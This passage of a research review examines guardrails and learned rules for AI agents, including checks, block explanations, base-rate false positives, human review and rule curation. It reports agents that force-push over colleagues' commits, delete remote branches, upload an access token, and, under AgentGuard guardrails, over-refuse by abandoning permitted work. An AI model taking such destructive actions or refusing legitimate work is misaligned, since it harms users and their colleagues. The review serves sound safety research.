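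Adding scope and checks improved compliance by another 16 points. The experiment can't show how much of this came from the checks, because the rules also stated their conditions more explicitly. The researchers also wrote the 29 text rules by hand, while their system built the structured ones.

The results measure compliance with one user's preferences about cleanup, workflow and style, not with rules against dangerous actions, which agents may follow more often. A compliance rate of 70% may be tolerable for a rule about debug files, but a team that wants to protect its shared branch needs a rate much closer to 100%.

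### Turning a rule into a check

A badly written check can enforce a different rule from the one the user wanted, so Zhou and colleagues' system tests each check before using it:

1. A model writes a specification of when the rule applies, when to check it, what evidence the check needs, and what counts as a violation. The check can take place before an action, after the agent produces a file, or before it delivers its reply.
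2. The model invents three to nine examples, including cases that comply with the rule, cases that violate it, and at least one to which it doesn't apply.
3. In a separate call, a model reviews the check and labels the examples without seeing the expected answers.
4. If the labels agree, the system runs the check on every example. It activates the check only if all the results are correct.
5. If anything fails, the system revises the check, for up to three rounds. A rule that still has no valid check remains available as text. If its meaning is unclear, the system doesn't use it at all.

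The system uses fixed programs for only three kinds of requirement: required fields in a structured reply, a word limit, and a value that must match exactly. The rule "Never force-push to main" doesn't obviously fit any of them, so a model would probably have to judge each push.

If the system doesn't supply the current state of the shared branch, the checker should return "unknown". The agent then receives a reminder, but the push goes ahead. This avoids blocking work on insufficient evidence, but a violation can get through whenever the system fails to collect the right evidence. A team could block these pushes instead, but this would interrupt some legitimate ones.

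Many rules never receive a check. In a test with 31 correctly written rules, 19 concerned behaviour that a checker couldn't judge from the available evidence, and the system correctly wrote no checks for them. It wrote checks for 11 of the other 12, and eight of these passed every validation example. An agent with many learned rules can therefore still depend on text for most of them.

The existing checks appear fairly accurate. In a separate test with six rules and 48 files or other results, the model correctly identified 23 of 24 violations and 22 of 24 acceptable results. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about eight in 100 acceptable results, which could be a considerable nuisance in a session with many acceptable actions. However, the sample is too small to give a reliable error rate.

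Another weakness of the validation is that the same model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote, reviewed and applied the checks in the experiments. Separate calls can catch careless mistakes, but if the model misunderstands what the user meant by "shared branch", it may make the same mistake at every stage, and more examples might not fix this.

The software Zhou and colleagues released also differs from the version they tested. In the experiments, the system could reject a tool call before it ran. The released plug-ins for Claude Code and Copilot CLI run their checks when the agent finishes a turn, and the one for Codex runs them after a tool call. All three plug-ins give the agent rules as text beforehand, but their checks could report a force-push only after it had happened.

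### The effects of selection, checking and repair

Zhou and colleagues also tested the parts of their system separately, with the same learned rules in every version. They used ClawArena, a benchmark of long tasks in which files and information change, and MemoryArena, a benchmark of requests for travel plans. Simulated users had supplied the corrections in an earlier learning phase.

The table shows the percentage of responses that violated at least one preference. "Before final repair" means the full system's response before its last chance to correct it, so earlier checks had already influenced that response.

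| Model and benchmark | All rules as text | Selected rules as text | Before final repair | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 54.6 | 49.8 | 36.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 58.7 | 55.5 | 44.1 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 86.3 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 16.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 12.6 |
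| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 18.2 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.5 |

Selecting relevant rules reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 points. On ClawArena, adding checks and repair reduced them by another 15 to 16 points, mostly before the final repair. On MemoryArena, the agents already followed the selected text rules fairly well, and the rest of the system improved the result by less than three points. Checks changed the agents' average task scores by no more than 0.7 points.

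These results support checking during the work as well as at the end. But there were only three simulated users, and the rates often differed widely between them. GPT-6 Luna was also both the checker and the final evaluator. Although the evaluator didn't see the earlier checks, the full system could correct the mistakes this model tends to notice before the final evaluation. A different evaluator, or the users themselves, might find a smaller improvement.

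Even the full system left many violations on ClawArena. The system requests at most three revisions per user message, then delivers the response and records any remaining violations. An agent can also appeal a judgment by providing evidence, and a separate model call decides whether to overturn the judgment. A successful appeal applies only to that response and doesn't change the rule.

Rule selection becomes less reliable as the collection grows. In a test with 16 tasks, the system found 93.3% of the relevant rules when it had 47 to choose from, but only 80.0% when it had 497. Rules against serious accidents, such as the one protecting colleagues' commits, should therefore always be active, without a selection step.

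### Prohibitions and positive instructions

A thumbs-down most naturally leads to a prohibition. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that prohibitions are also the better kind of rule for coding agents.

The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems. An agent solves a problem if its changes pass the project's tests. They ran every problem three times without rules and kept 58 that the agent solved once or twice. They excluded problems that it always or never solved because those would have been of little use for measuring the effect of rules.

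The agent solved 50.0% of these problems without rules. It solved 63.8% with either carefully chosen rules or rule files picked at random. Even rules for the wrong kind of software, or rules with their sentences in random order, seemed to help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that instructions make the agent work more carefully, whatever they contain.

But the evidence for any benefit is weak. None of the seven sets of rules differed significantly from the version without rules when compared individually. The researchers rely on all seven having done better, which would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. But all seven were compared with the same run without rules, which may have scored low by chance. In the next experiment, the agent averaged 60.3% without rules. Only two of the seven sets had scored higher than that, and one had scored the same.

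The claim about prohibitions comes from a separate experiment with 18 rules and 35 problems. The agent solved 65.7% of the problems with all the rules. The researchers then removed one rule at a time and counted any change of more than five percentage points as an effect:

- Removing any of three rules made the results worse. All three were prohibitions: don't refactor unrelated code (reorganise it without changing what it does), don't install new dependencies, and don't modify unrelated files.
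- Removing any of four other rules made the results better. All four were positive instructions: read the test files, follow the code style, handle edge cases, and preserve backward compatibility.
- Removing any of the remaining 11 made little difference. Two of these were prohibitions.

A division this clean among seven rules would occur by chance about one time in 35. But each problem accounts for 2.9 percentage points, so a change in two problems was enough to count as an effect. With a ten-point threshold, the pattern is no longer statistically significant, and a test without a threshold doesn't find a significant difference either. Only the rule against refactoring unrelated code had a significant effect by itself. Removing it caused a drop of 20 points, but this would not be significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules.

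In another part of the study, a prohibition was among the worst rules, which contradicts the simple division into good prohibitions and bad instructions. The researchers applied each rule alone to 17 problems that the agent usually solved. With the prohibition on installing dependencies, the agent failed four of them, compared with the two or so failures that would have been normal without any rule. Zhang and colleagues describe the overall pattern as suggestive and call for tests with other agents.

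Their explanation is still plausible. A prohibition affects the agent only when it is about to do the forbidden thing, while an instruction such as "handle edge cases" adds work to every task. The benchmark also rewards small, targeted changes, which favours rules against unnecessary changes. It measures whether the agent fixes bugs, not whether it obeys the rules or avoids accidents.

The study doesn't show that a prohibition should leave out an alternative action. "Always merge before pushing" adds a step to every push, but "if a push would remove other people's commits, merge them first" adds one only when there is a danger. A conditional rule like this fits the study's explanation even though it contains a positive instruction.

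### What happens after a block

If a check blocks a force-push without giving a reason, the agent can't tell whether the problem is the `--force` option, the branch or pushing in general. A useful message would include the specific danger, for example that the push would remove two commits from main, and the alternative from the rule's Instead field.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much such explanations matter by changing what the judge sent to the agent. Normally the agent received the reason for the block, the relevant policy and a suggested action. In one version, the researchers kept the judge's verdict on whether the action was risky but replaced the rest with unrelated text, such as a remark about the folders in the workspace.

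With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent's model, unrelated text lowered the task completion score from 82.4 to 71.9 but raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6. A useful explanation therefore seems to help the agent finish its work, but the block can improve safety without one. Unrelated text also raised safety and lowered completion with GLM-5.3-Flash, but it lowered both with Gemini-3.7-Flash.

For GLM and Gemini, removing the explanation had the same kinds of effect as replacing it with unrelated text, which might confuse an agent more than a bare refusal does. The researchers removed the reason and the suggested alternative together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

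Another version reversed the judge's verdicts as well as its explanations, so the system tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini's safety score reached 100, with a completion score of 4.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a high safety score alone can't show that a check or its explanations work well.

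More accurate information didn't consistently help either. The researchers replaced the judge's predictions with the observed results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose by about ten points, but the other two models' scores fell slightly.

A suggested alternative also has to be possible. In one household task, an agent was supposed to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The system blocked the action and told the agent to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it. The agent then proposed pouring again. The judge rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the system allowed the action although the strip was still on. The agent failed both the safety check and the task.

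The same sequence could occur with Git. An agent follows the advice to merge its colleagues' commits, the merge fails because two people have changed the same lines, and the agent proposes the force-push again. If a model judges each proposal afresh, it might accept the failed merge as a reason to allow the push. A program that compares the commits on the two branches would block the push again, because it would still remove colleagues' work.

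After the agent has made a set number of failed attempts, Naik and colleagues' system blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the history and all the feedback. For a rejected force-push, that person could resolve the merge conflict or approve an exception in the rare case where the team has agreed to rewrite the branch.

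## Legitimate work that learned rules stop

An agent that follows its rules perfectly can still fail its user if the rules stop work the user wanted. Even a fairly accurate rule can stop a lot of legitimate work, because most tool calls are harmless.

Take an invented example. An agent makes 10,000 tool calls, and 10 of them are harmful. A rule catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly stops 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100 calls. So about 100 of the rule's 109 blocks, or 92%, are mistakes. With the same rule and a different rate of harm, the result changes completely:

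| Harmful calls in 10,000 | Harmful calls stopped | Legitimate calls stopped | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 99% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |

The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector by its error rates without considering how rare the event is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this to programs that look for attackers in computer systems, and argues that false alarms limit them more than missed attacks do. False alarms also limit the rule in the example. Even if it caught all ten harmful calls, 91% of its blocks would be mistakes. For half of the blocks to be correct, the rule could wrongly stop only about 0.09% of legitimate calls.

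Anthropic's internal incident log includes harmful calls in which agents deleted remote Git branches, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, or tried to change a production database. But a list of incidents isn't enough to calculate the rate of harmful calls, which also depends on how many harmless calls the agents made.

A rule can be worth having even if most of its blocks are wrong. If a lost commit is 20 times as bad as a delayed push, blocking is worthwhile when more than about 5% of the blocks are correct. With 10 harmful calls in 10,000, about 8% of blocks are correct, so the rule is just worth keeping. With one harmful call in 10,000, fewer than 1% of blocks are correct, and the rule does more harm than good.

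Narrowing the set of calls a rule inspects greatly reduces wrongful blocks. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 calls are pushes, and all ten harmful calls are among them. A rule that inspects only pushes, with the same error rates, wrongly stops about two of the 190 legitimate ones, so only 17% of its blocks are mistakes. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which calls it covers. At a rate of 1% per tool call, a session with 200 legitimate calls has an 87% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent.

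Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of bad cases than ordinary work does. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses for agents that serve its customers. A model checks each user request and agent reply against a description of the agent's purpose. In the paper's benchmark, about half of the messages deserved blocking, and 96.3% of the guardrail's blocks were correct. It wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. If only one message in 1,000 deserved blocking, fewer than 3% of its blocks would be correct at the same error rates.

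### Fewer abnormal actions, more abandoned work

*AgentGuard* gives the most detailed measurement of how learned rules interfere with legitimate work. Its 15 text guardrails, learned without user votes, cause over-refusal, where the agent refuses, skips or abandons work that it was allowed to do and could have done safely.

Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted 100 held-out tasks three times without the guardrails and three times with them, for 300 runs in each condition. Each run started from a fresh copy of Click, a Python library for building command-line programs. Every task had several steps, one of which was a trap: an unsafe request, a missing file, command or interface, or an instruction too ambiguous to follow without asking. The other steps were ordinary work that the agent should complete if it still could.

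Three reviewers independently read all 600 records and then settled their disagreements. They called a run abnormal if the agent exceeded the task's limits, damaged the project or its environment, recovered unsafely from a failure, or reported something the evidence didn't support. A run fully succeeded only if the agent took no abnormal action, responded correctly to the trap, and completed all the legitimate work that remained possible.

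| Outcome | Without guardrails | With guardrails | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% | −42.3 (−51.7 to −33.0) |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% | +37.7 (+28.3 to +47.0) |
| Legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% | −7.0 (−17.0 to +3.0) |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 19.3% | +19.3 (+12.7 to +26.7) |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% | +13.3 (+5.3 to +21.7) |

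The guardrails prevented a lot of bad behaviour in these tasks, and they didn't do it merely by making the agent refuse everything, because full success also rose. Abnormal actions occurred only without the guardrails in 41 tasks, only with them in three, and both with and without them in another 33. The guardrails added only 2.5% to the average expense and 3.9% to the average time.

The fall in completed legitimate work was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that there is no evidence of a systematic reduction. That reading is generous, because the confidence interval includes a loss of 17 points, the rise in over-refusal is significant, and the reviewers attributed lost legitimate work to the guardrails in 55 runs. The number of runs with all legitimate work completed fell by only 21, presumably because the guardrails helped the agent finish its work in some other runs.

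The reviewers also sorted the 300 guarded runs by what the guardrails had changed:

| Effect of the guardrails | Runs |
|---|---|
| Prevented an abnormal action, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Prevented an abnormal action, but legitimate work was lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, with nothing prevented | 25 |
| Caused an abnormal action | 6 |
| Caused an abnormal action and lost legitimate work | 1 |

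In 26 runs, or about 9%, the user would have lost legitimate work and gained nothing. Guardrails about running commands and recovering from failures had the most beneficial effects, at 120. Guardrails about reports and output files had 29 adverse effects, and those about understanding the task and finding files had 27. A team that wanted to reduce over-refusal could start with these last two groups.

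Every task tested contained a trap, so the experiment can't show how often the guardrails disrupt tasks without one. Most ordinary tasks have no trap. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks do. If the guardrails prevented an abnormal action in 43% of those 20, as they did in the experiment, they would prevent about nine. If they also disrupted 2% of the other 980, a rate invented for this example, they would disrupt about 20 tasks.

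The true figure may well be much lower than 19.3%. The researchers say the main problem is that the agent gives up on the rest of a task after a guardrail correctly stops one step, and an agent that never meets a trap has less reason to give up. Pal and colleagues found a similar effect when one message combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one. Their guardrail blocked 92.2% of these messages. Counting those blocks as mistakes raises its false positive rate from 3.6% to 17.1%.

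The reviewers could see which runs had guardrails, because the guardrail text appeared in the records. They agreed closely before discussing their differences (a kappa of 0.87), but they could have shared a bias if they had the same expectations. They might have excused borderline actions in guarded runs, which would exaggerate the guardrails' benefit. They also found no over-refusal in the 300 unguarded runs, although the agent completed all the feasible legitimate work in fewer than half of them. Perhaps they were quicker to interpret an unfinished step as a refusal when they had just read a guardrail, which would exaggerate how much over-refusal the guardrails caused.

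The experiment also didn't compare the learned rules with general advice to be careful. Zhang and colleagues' agent solved as many problems with randomly picked rule files as with carefully chosen ones, so some of the benefit here might come from having extra instructions of any kind. The experiment used only one model and one repository, so we can't tell how much the rates would change elsewhere.

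### No false positives in 85 tasks

Xiao and colleagues tested their incident-response system, AIR, on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, and report that it flagged none of them as an accident. The household tasks were deliberately similar to dangerous ones, so a rule that reacted to the word "microwave" would have produced false positives.

The test found no mistakes in 85 tasks, but it can't rule out a true mistake rate of up to about 3.5%. If the true rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes is (1 − *p*)^85, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3.5%.

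The evidence is even weaker because the agent completed only 53 of the tasks, 45 in the household and eight in the browser. The browser failures came from the agent's difficulty with complex web pages, not from the safety rules. But an agent that gets stuck early may never take an action that would trigger a rule. Counting only the completed tasks raises the limit to about 5.5%. The researchers didn't report testing the coding agent on safe tasks.

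More importantly, the test covered only detection rules that people had written in advance, not the blocking rules that the agent writes after an accident. Xiao and colleagues tested the blocking rules, which judge the agent's plan, on repeated rounds of risky tasks to see whether accidents stopped. They report no test of these rules on safe tasks, which matters because a learned rule that blocked every use of the Python tool would have prevented the same accidents.

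Judging plans may also be harder. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared safety checks for agents that control robots or simulated bodies. Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, raised false alarms in 18.39% of cases when it checked plans, but in only 2.68% when it checked at the perception stage. For another model, EMBGuard, the rates were 26.76% and 18.06%. The paper suggests that detailed plans contain action verbs that look risky out of context. None of these checks was a rule learned from an accident, but a learned rule whose check begins "plan suggests" could easily raise false alarms for the same reason.

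Checks also delay work that they allow. Xiao and colleagues found that the average time for safe tasks rose from 27 to 40 seconds for household tasks and from 65 to 91 seconds for browser tasks. They suggest running a fast filter first, so that the slower check examines only commands that match a risky pattern.

A check's configuration can greatly affect how much legitimate work it blocks. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for separating an agent's reasoning from its actions, tested the same 50 legitimate actions under two settings. The default setting blocked none, and the strictest blocked 18. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection (text written to hijack a model) caused 14 of the 18 blocks by mistaking ordinary file edits, emails and web requests for attacks. It reported a confidence of 1.00 each time, so raising the confidence threshold for a block would not have helped. The default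 setting instead sends the types of action this classifier often misjudges to a model that considers the context.

### Appeals, expiry and human review

Users don't appeal every wrongful block, so a count of appeals can greatly understate the number of mistakes. If users appeal 10 of the 100 wrongful blocks in the invented example, the rule's owner sees 109 blocks and 10 appeals, and might conclude that 9% of the blocks were mistakes. The true figure is 92%. Reviewing 20 blocks chosen at random would reveal about 18 mistakes on average.

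Appeals can improve a rule only if the system records which rule caused each block and counts successful appeals against that rule. LiSA's evidence gate works somewhat like this, because each contradicting report lowers a rule's score. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the agent makes the appeal, and a successful appeal changes only the current response. This prevents the agent from permanently arguing its way out of a rule, but a faulty rule stays in place and can block the same legitimate work again.

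ThumbGate expires stale blocks, which removes rules without anyone having to complain. Expiry suits a rule such as "don't push before Friday's release", which should lapse on Friday. But disuse is a poor reason to delete a rule against a rare accident. A rule that protects the shared branch may block nothing for a year and then prevent the loss of a week's work. Deleting unused rules also won't remove a bad rule that blocks something every day. For serious harms, it seems safer to have a person review the rule's past blocks on a fixed date and then renew or retire it.

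Pal and colleagues describe a more thorough procedure. Uber's guardrail works from lists of allowed and forbidden kinds of request, and staff revise these lists when they find mistakes:

1. The system samples real conversations. A stronger model judges whether each one is permissible, without seeing the guardrail's decision.
2. People review the cases where the two models disagree, as well as a sample of those where they agree.
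3. A separate program groups the confirmed mistakes and proposes changes to a draft. It can't alter the labels, approve its own proposal or change the rules in use.
4. The team tests the draft on cases that played no part in writing it: clear-cut examples, attacks, and recent real conversations. Near-identical cases stay on the same side of the split, so the draft can't pass by having seen a copy.
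5. After a person approves it, the draft runs in "shadow mode", where it records decisions on real traffic without enforcing them.
6. If it performs well, the team enforces it for a limited share of traffic and then generally. If it performs badly, the previous version stays in force or returns.

Reviewing a sample of cases where the models agree matters because both can make the same mistake. Pal and colleagues also warn against treating either the share of blocked messages or the disagreements between two versions as an error rate. To calculate an error rate, someone has to establish which decisions were right.

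They report a false positive rate below 1% in production and say that fewer than 2% of forbidden messages get through. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't give the number of cases behind them. The guardrail checks only users' requests and the agent's final replies, so it would not detect a force-push in the middle of a task.

Their benchmark shows that revising a list can be better than adding another. After one round of revising the list of allowed requests based on past errors, the share of forbidden messages that got through fell from 9.9% to 4.7%, and wrongful blocks stayed at about 3.6%. Adding a list of forbidden requests then reduced that share to 2.0%, but more than doubled wrongful blocks, to 8.2%. For every 1,000 messages of each kind, the second list stopped 27 more forbidden messages and 46 more legitimate ones.

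Prevention rules are lists of forbidden actions, so they might well accumulate wrongful blocks in the same way. A team could use shadow mode to find these blocks before a new rule interrupts anyone. Harmful actions still go ahead during the trial, so the team may prefer to enforce a narrow version of a rule against serious harm while it tests a broader one.

### Leaving rules out at random

Reviewing blocked actions doesn't show how a rule affects the rest of the agent's work, particularly if the rule is text and blocks nothing. Measuring that effect requires comparing similar tasks with and without the rule. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* by randomly choosing which rules the agent receives.

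Their rules are lessons that the agent writes for itself after training tasks and reads during later ones. Most come from automatic scores, and none from users' thumbs-downs. The researchers call a collection of lessons a playbook, and they used two existing systems to write playbooks. ACE adds lessons one at a time and never removes any, while Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites the whole collection after each batch of tasks.

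ACE wrote both helpful and harmful playbooks from the same training tasks. In AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate nine simulated apps, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 78.4 out of 100 without a playbook. With three playbooks that ACE wrote from those tasks in different orders, the model scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0. The largest drop from any playbook in the study was almost 70 points.

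The researchers' method, Randomized Block Curation, finds the harmful parts in these steps:

1. A program sorts the lessons in a playbook into eight groups by topic.
2. The agent attempts 600 to 684 practice tasks, counting repeats. For each attempt, the program in effect tosses a coin for every group to decide whether the agent receives it.
3. The program estimates each group's effect from the difference in success with and without it, after allowing for the difficulty of each task.
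4. It keeps the groups with a positive effect, best first, until they fill 40% of the playbook's original length.
5. It repeats this for three playbooks, then compares the three shortened versions, the three originals and no playbook at all on new practice attempts. The agent uses whichever scores best.

The central calculation is simple:

effect of a group = average success with the group − average success without it

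The comparison is fair because the coin tosses ensure that, on average, attempts with and without a particular group involve equally difficult tasks and the same mixture of other groups. Every attempt also provides information about all eight groups, so leaving out one group at a time would take 4.5 times as many attempts to reach the same precision.

Single lessons usually have too small an effect to measure this way. With 684 attempts that either pass or fail, the standard error of an estimated effect can be almost four percentage points, so a lesson that changes the success rate by two points would be indistinguishable from noise. The drawback of using groups is that a good lesson in a bad group is discarded with the rest.

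The researchers tested the method with three models on AppWorld, online shopping and household tasks. These are the average scores over 19 combinations of memory system, model and benchmark:

| What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| The whole playbook | 55.5 |
| Lessons selected by the memory system's own judgment | 53.8 |
| The best of three whole playbooks, or none, according to practice scores | 66.4 |
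| Randomized Block Curation | 66.9 |

Measuring success was clearly better than relying on the agent's opinion of its own lessons, but nearly all of the improvement came from comparing whole playbooks, which needs no random groups. Removing the harmful groups helped more when ACE kept adding lessons for longer, where it scored 3.1 points higher on average than choosing among whole playbooks. A collection of prevention rules that only grows would presumably benefit in the same way.

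The most harmful rules in AppWorld show how a system can misinterpret feedback that gives only a verdict. In one version of the experiment, the model that wrote the rules was told only whether each task had passed or failed. It wrongly concluded that the checker always required a text answer when the agent called `complete_task`, the command that ends a task. Many tasks required no answer, and supplying one could make them fail.

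This happened with all three models. With the worst group of these rules, the 27-billion-parameter model gave an answer in 69.0% of the tasks that expected none, compared with 37.5% without the group. Its success rate was 25.0% with the group and 53.9% without it. Yet ACE had marked one of the rules as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Every task ended with `complete_task`, so the rule seemed relevant every time, and ACE never compared the result with how the task would have gone without it.

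When the researchers showed the model which tests had failed, it wrote no such rules. A thumbs-down without a reason gives as little information as "failed", so a system that learns from such feedback could make the same kind of mistake. Detailed feedback didn't prevent every bad playbook, though. The three playbooks that scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 all came from the version with detailed test results.

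Applying the method to prevention rules requires a suitable measure of success. Pham and colleagues measure whether the agent completes its task. A force-push may complete a task and still destroy a colleague's work, so a rule against it could look harmful by that measure. The choice of measure also affects how *AgentGuard*'s guardrails are assessed. They appear to lower completed legitimate work by seven points, but they raise full success, which also takes abnormal actions into account, by 13 points.

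Rare accidents are also hard to measure. If a rule reduces harmful calls from 10 in 10,000 to one in 10,000, an experiment would need about 24,000 calls to show this clearly, half of them without the rule, and about a dozen harmful calls would go ahead. Nobody should run that experiment on a team's real shared branch, but it could run on a disposable copy of the repository if the practice tasks resemble the real ones. In daily use, teams could limit random omission to rules about matters such as commit messages or debug files.

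The full method uses too many tokens to be practical for most individual users. With ACE, writing and testing three playbooks took an average of 1.16 billion tokens, compared with 227 million for writing a single playbook without testing it. The researchers tried to save effort by having a model judge whether each task succeeded. With the two Qwen models and only pass or fail feedback, every version of this judge led to a bad selection of lessons.

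## Whether rules hold in later tasks and sessions

A learned rule is useful if the agent makes fewer mistakes of the same kind in later sessions, without the user repeating the correction. A system can seem to achieve this when it is only recognising tasks it has seen before, or when someone is still correcting it during the test.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test of learned rules should meet these conditions:

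- Learning stops before the test, and the rules stay frozen during it.
- The test tasks are new. Each whole task belongs either to learning or to testing.
- Nobody corrects the agent during the test.
- The tasks give the agent a real opportunity to repeat the mistake.
- The researchers score both repeated mistakes and task success, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules.
- The same agent also attempts the tasks without the rules.

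Researchers can easily forget to include test tasks in which the agent could break the rule. If none of the tasks involves Git, for example, the agent can't force-push, so a rule against force-pushing gets a perfect score without having any effect.

The result also depends on how much the later cases differ from the original one:

| Later case | Example after the first force-push to main | What it shows if the rule works |
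|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | The agent runs `git push --force origin main` again | The system stored the rule and applied it |
| Similar case | The agent runs `git push -f origin release` and removes a colleague's commits | The rule doesn't depend on accidental details |
| New kind of case | The agent overwrites a colleague's page in a shared wiki | The rule expresses a broader principle about other people's work |

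A rule that misses a new kind of case isn't necessarily faulty, because one broad enough to protect the wiki might also interrupt many ordinary edits. But a rule that stops only exact repeats is of little use to anyone whose work varies.

To test whether a rule holds in later tasks, researchers have to decide in advance which mistakes count as similar. *PRECEPT* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by agents, uses the types listed in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It tests whether an agent that has fixed a flaw introduces another of the same type in a later task.

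Some of the experiments already described used new cases, including *AgentGuard*'s held-out tasks and the held-out cases on which Kim and colleagues scored LiSA.

### Corrections from simulated users

The main experiment by Zhou and colleagues meets most of the conditions. They wrote profiles describing how three users preferred an agent to behave, and had a model play each user. During learning, the simulated user could make at most one correction per question. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agent new tasks without further feedback. Each task started in a fresh session, so only the stored rules carried over.

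The agent learned from eight ClawArena scenarios with 240 questions and was tested on 16 new scenarios with 474 questions. It also learned from 30 MemoryArena travel-planning tasks with 211 questions and was tested on 60 new tasks with 415 questions. The violation rate is again the percentage of answers that broke at least one preference. PGMem, which stores memories in a graph linked to a user profile, was the best competing method in all six comparisons.

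| Model and benchmark | Violations, no memory | Violations, PGMem | Violations, Zhou and colleagues' system | Task score, no memory | Task score, Zhou and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 73.6 | 34.7 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 88.1 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5 | 36.5 | 13.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
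| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2 | 15.6 | 12.6 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 | 53.4 |

The corrections clearly affected later tasks. The system led PGMem by a large margin in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, Sol on MemoryArena, it led by three points, but its own result varied by more than that between users. Task scores barely changed, but were slightly lower than without memory in five of the six comparisons.

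Many violations remained, especially with Claude Haiku 4.5, which broke at least one preference in more than two thirds of its ClawArena answers. The measure is strict because an answer that breaks one preference counts the same as an answer that breaks several. If ten preferences applied to every answer and the agent followed each one 96% of the time, about a third of its answers would contain a violation.

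With Luna on ClawArena, about half of the system's 39-point lead over PGMem came from the learned rules themselves. When the agent was given all the rules as text, without the rest of the system, 54.6% of its answers contained violations. The other half of the lead came from selecting relevant rules, checking and repair. With Haiku, the text alone left violations in 86.3% of answers, hardly better than PGMem. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare the methods on equal terms. PGMem retrieved only one passage per test question, and the methods did not all get the same amount of computation.

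Without memory, nearly every ClawArena answer broke a preference, so the preferences evidently applied to almost every question. The experiment therefore tests similar cases well but rare ones poorly. A preference that applies everywhere can also prompt the same correction many times during learning, and the simulated user could make up to 240 corrections on ClawArena. So despite the system's name, TellOnce, the experiment doesn't show that one correction is enough. A rule against force-pushing would give the user far fewer chances to correct the agent.

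The scoring might also miss cases where the agent applies a rule too broadly. Zhou and colleagues do not count a violation when none of the user's preferences applies to a question. If the agent follows a learned rule where the user never wanted it, the mistake may appear only as a lower task score, or not at all.

The simulated users were checked for realism against 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. A researcher had corrected the agent in 357 of these moments and stayed silent in the rest. The simulator recognised 95.3% of the real corrections and stayed silent in 94.0% of the other cases. But it identified the preference behind the correction only 66.8% of the time. In the remaining third, a system learning from the simulator could have learned a different rule from the one the researcher wanted.

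Nearly half of the moments in this check were corrections, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. If only 5% were corrections, then at the same error rates, more than half of the simulator's complaints would come when the real user had none. The check supports using the simulator to generate plausible feedback, but not to estimate how often real users would object.

Zhou and colleagues also tested feedback meant to improve the work rather than express a user's personal preferences. They used SWE-Together, a collection of coding tasks in which a simulated user answers questions, clarifies requirements and points out problems. Their system learned rules from 60 tasks, then attempted 49 others without changing those rules. The researchers deliberately included tasks from the same groups of repositories in both sets, mostly using earlier tasks for learning and later ones for testing.

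The quality of the agent's first answer rose from 36.4 to 38.2 with Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with Sol. The gains are small, but they are the cleaner measure because the user had not yet commented on the test task. After a conversation of up to 16 answers, Luna scored 58.2 with the system and 57.6 without it, while Sol scored 68.2 with it and 62.8 without it. Part of Sol's larger gain may come from additional revisions, because the system could revise each answer up to twice to comply with its rules before the user saw it.

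### The same dangerous tasks three times

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the blocking rules in AIR, their incident-response system, reduced accidents over three rounds. The agent had no blocking rules in the first round and wrote them after its accidents. It used these rules in the second and third rounds, and could add or refine rules after another accident.

| Agent | Tasks per round | Accidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final number of rules |
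|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

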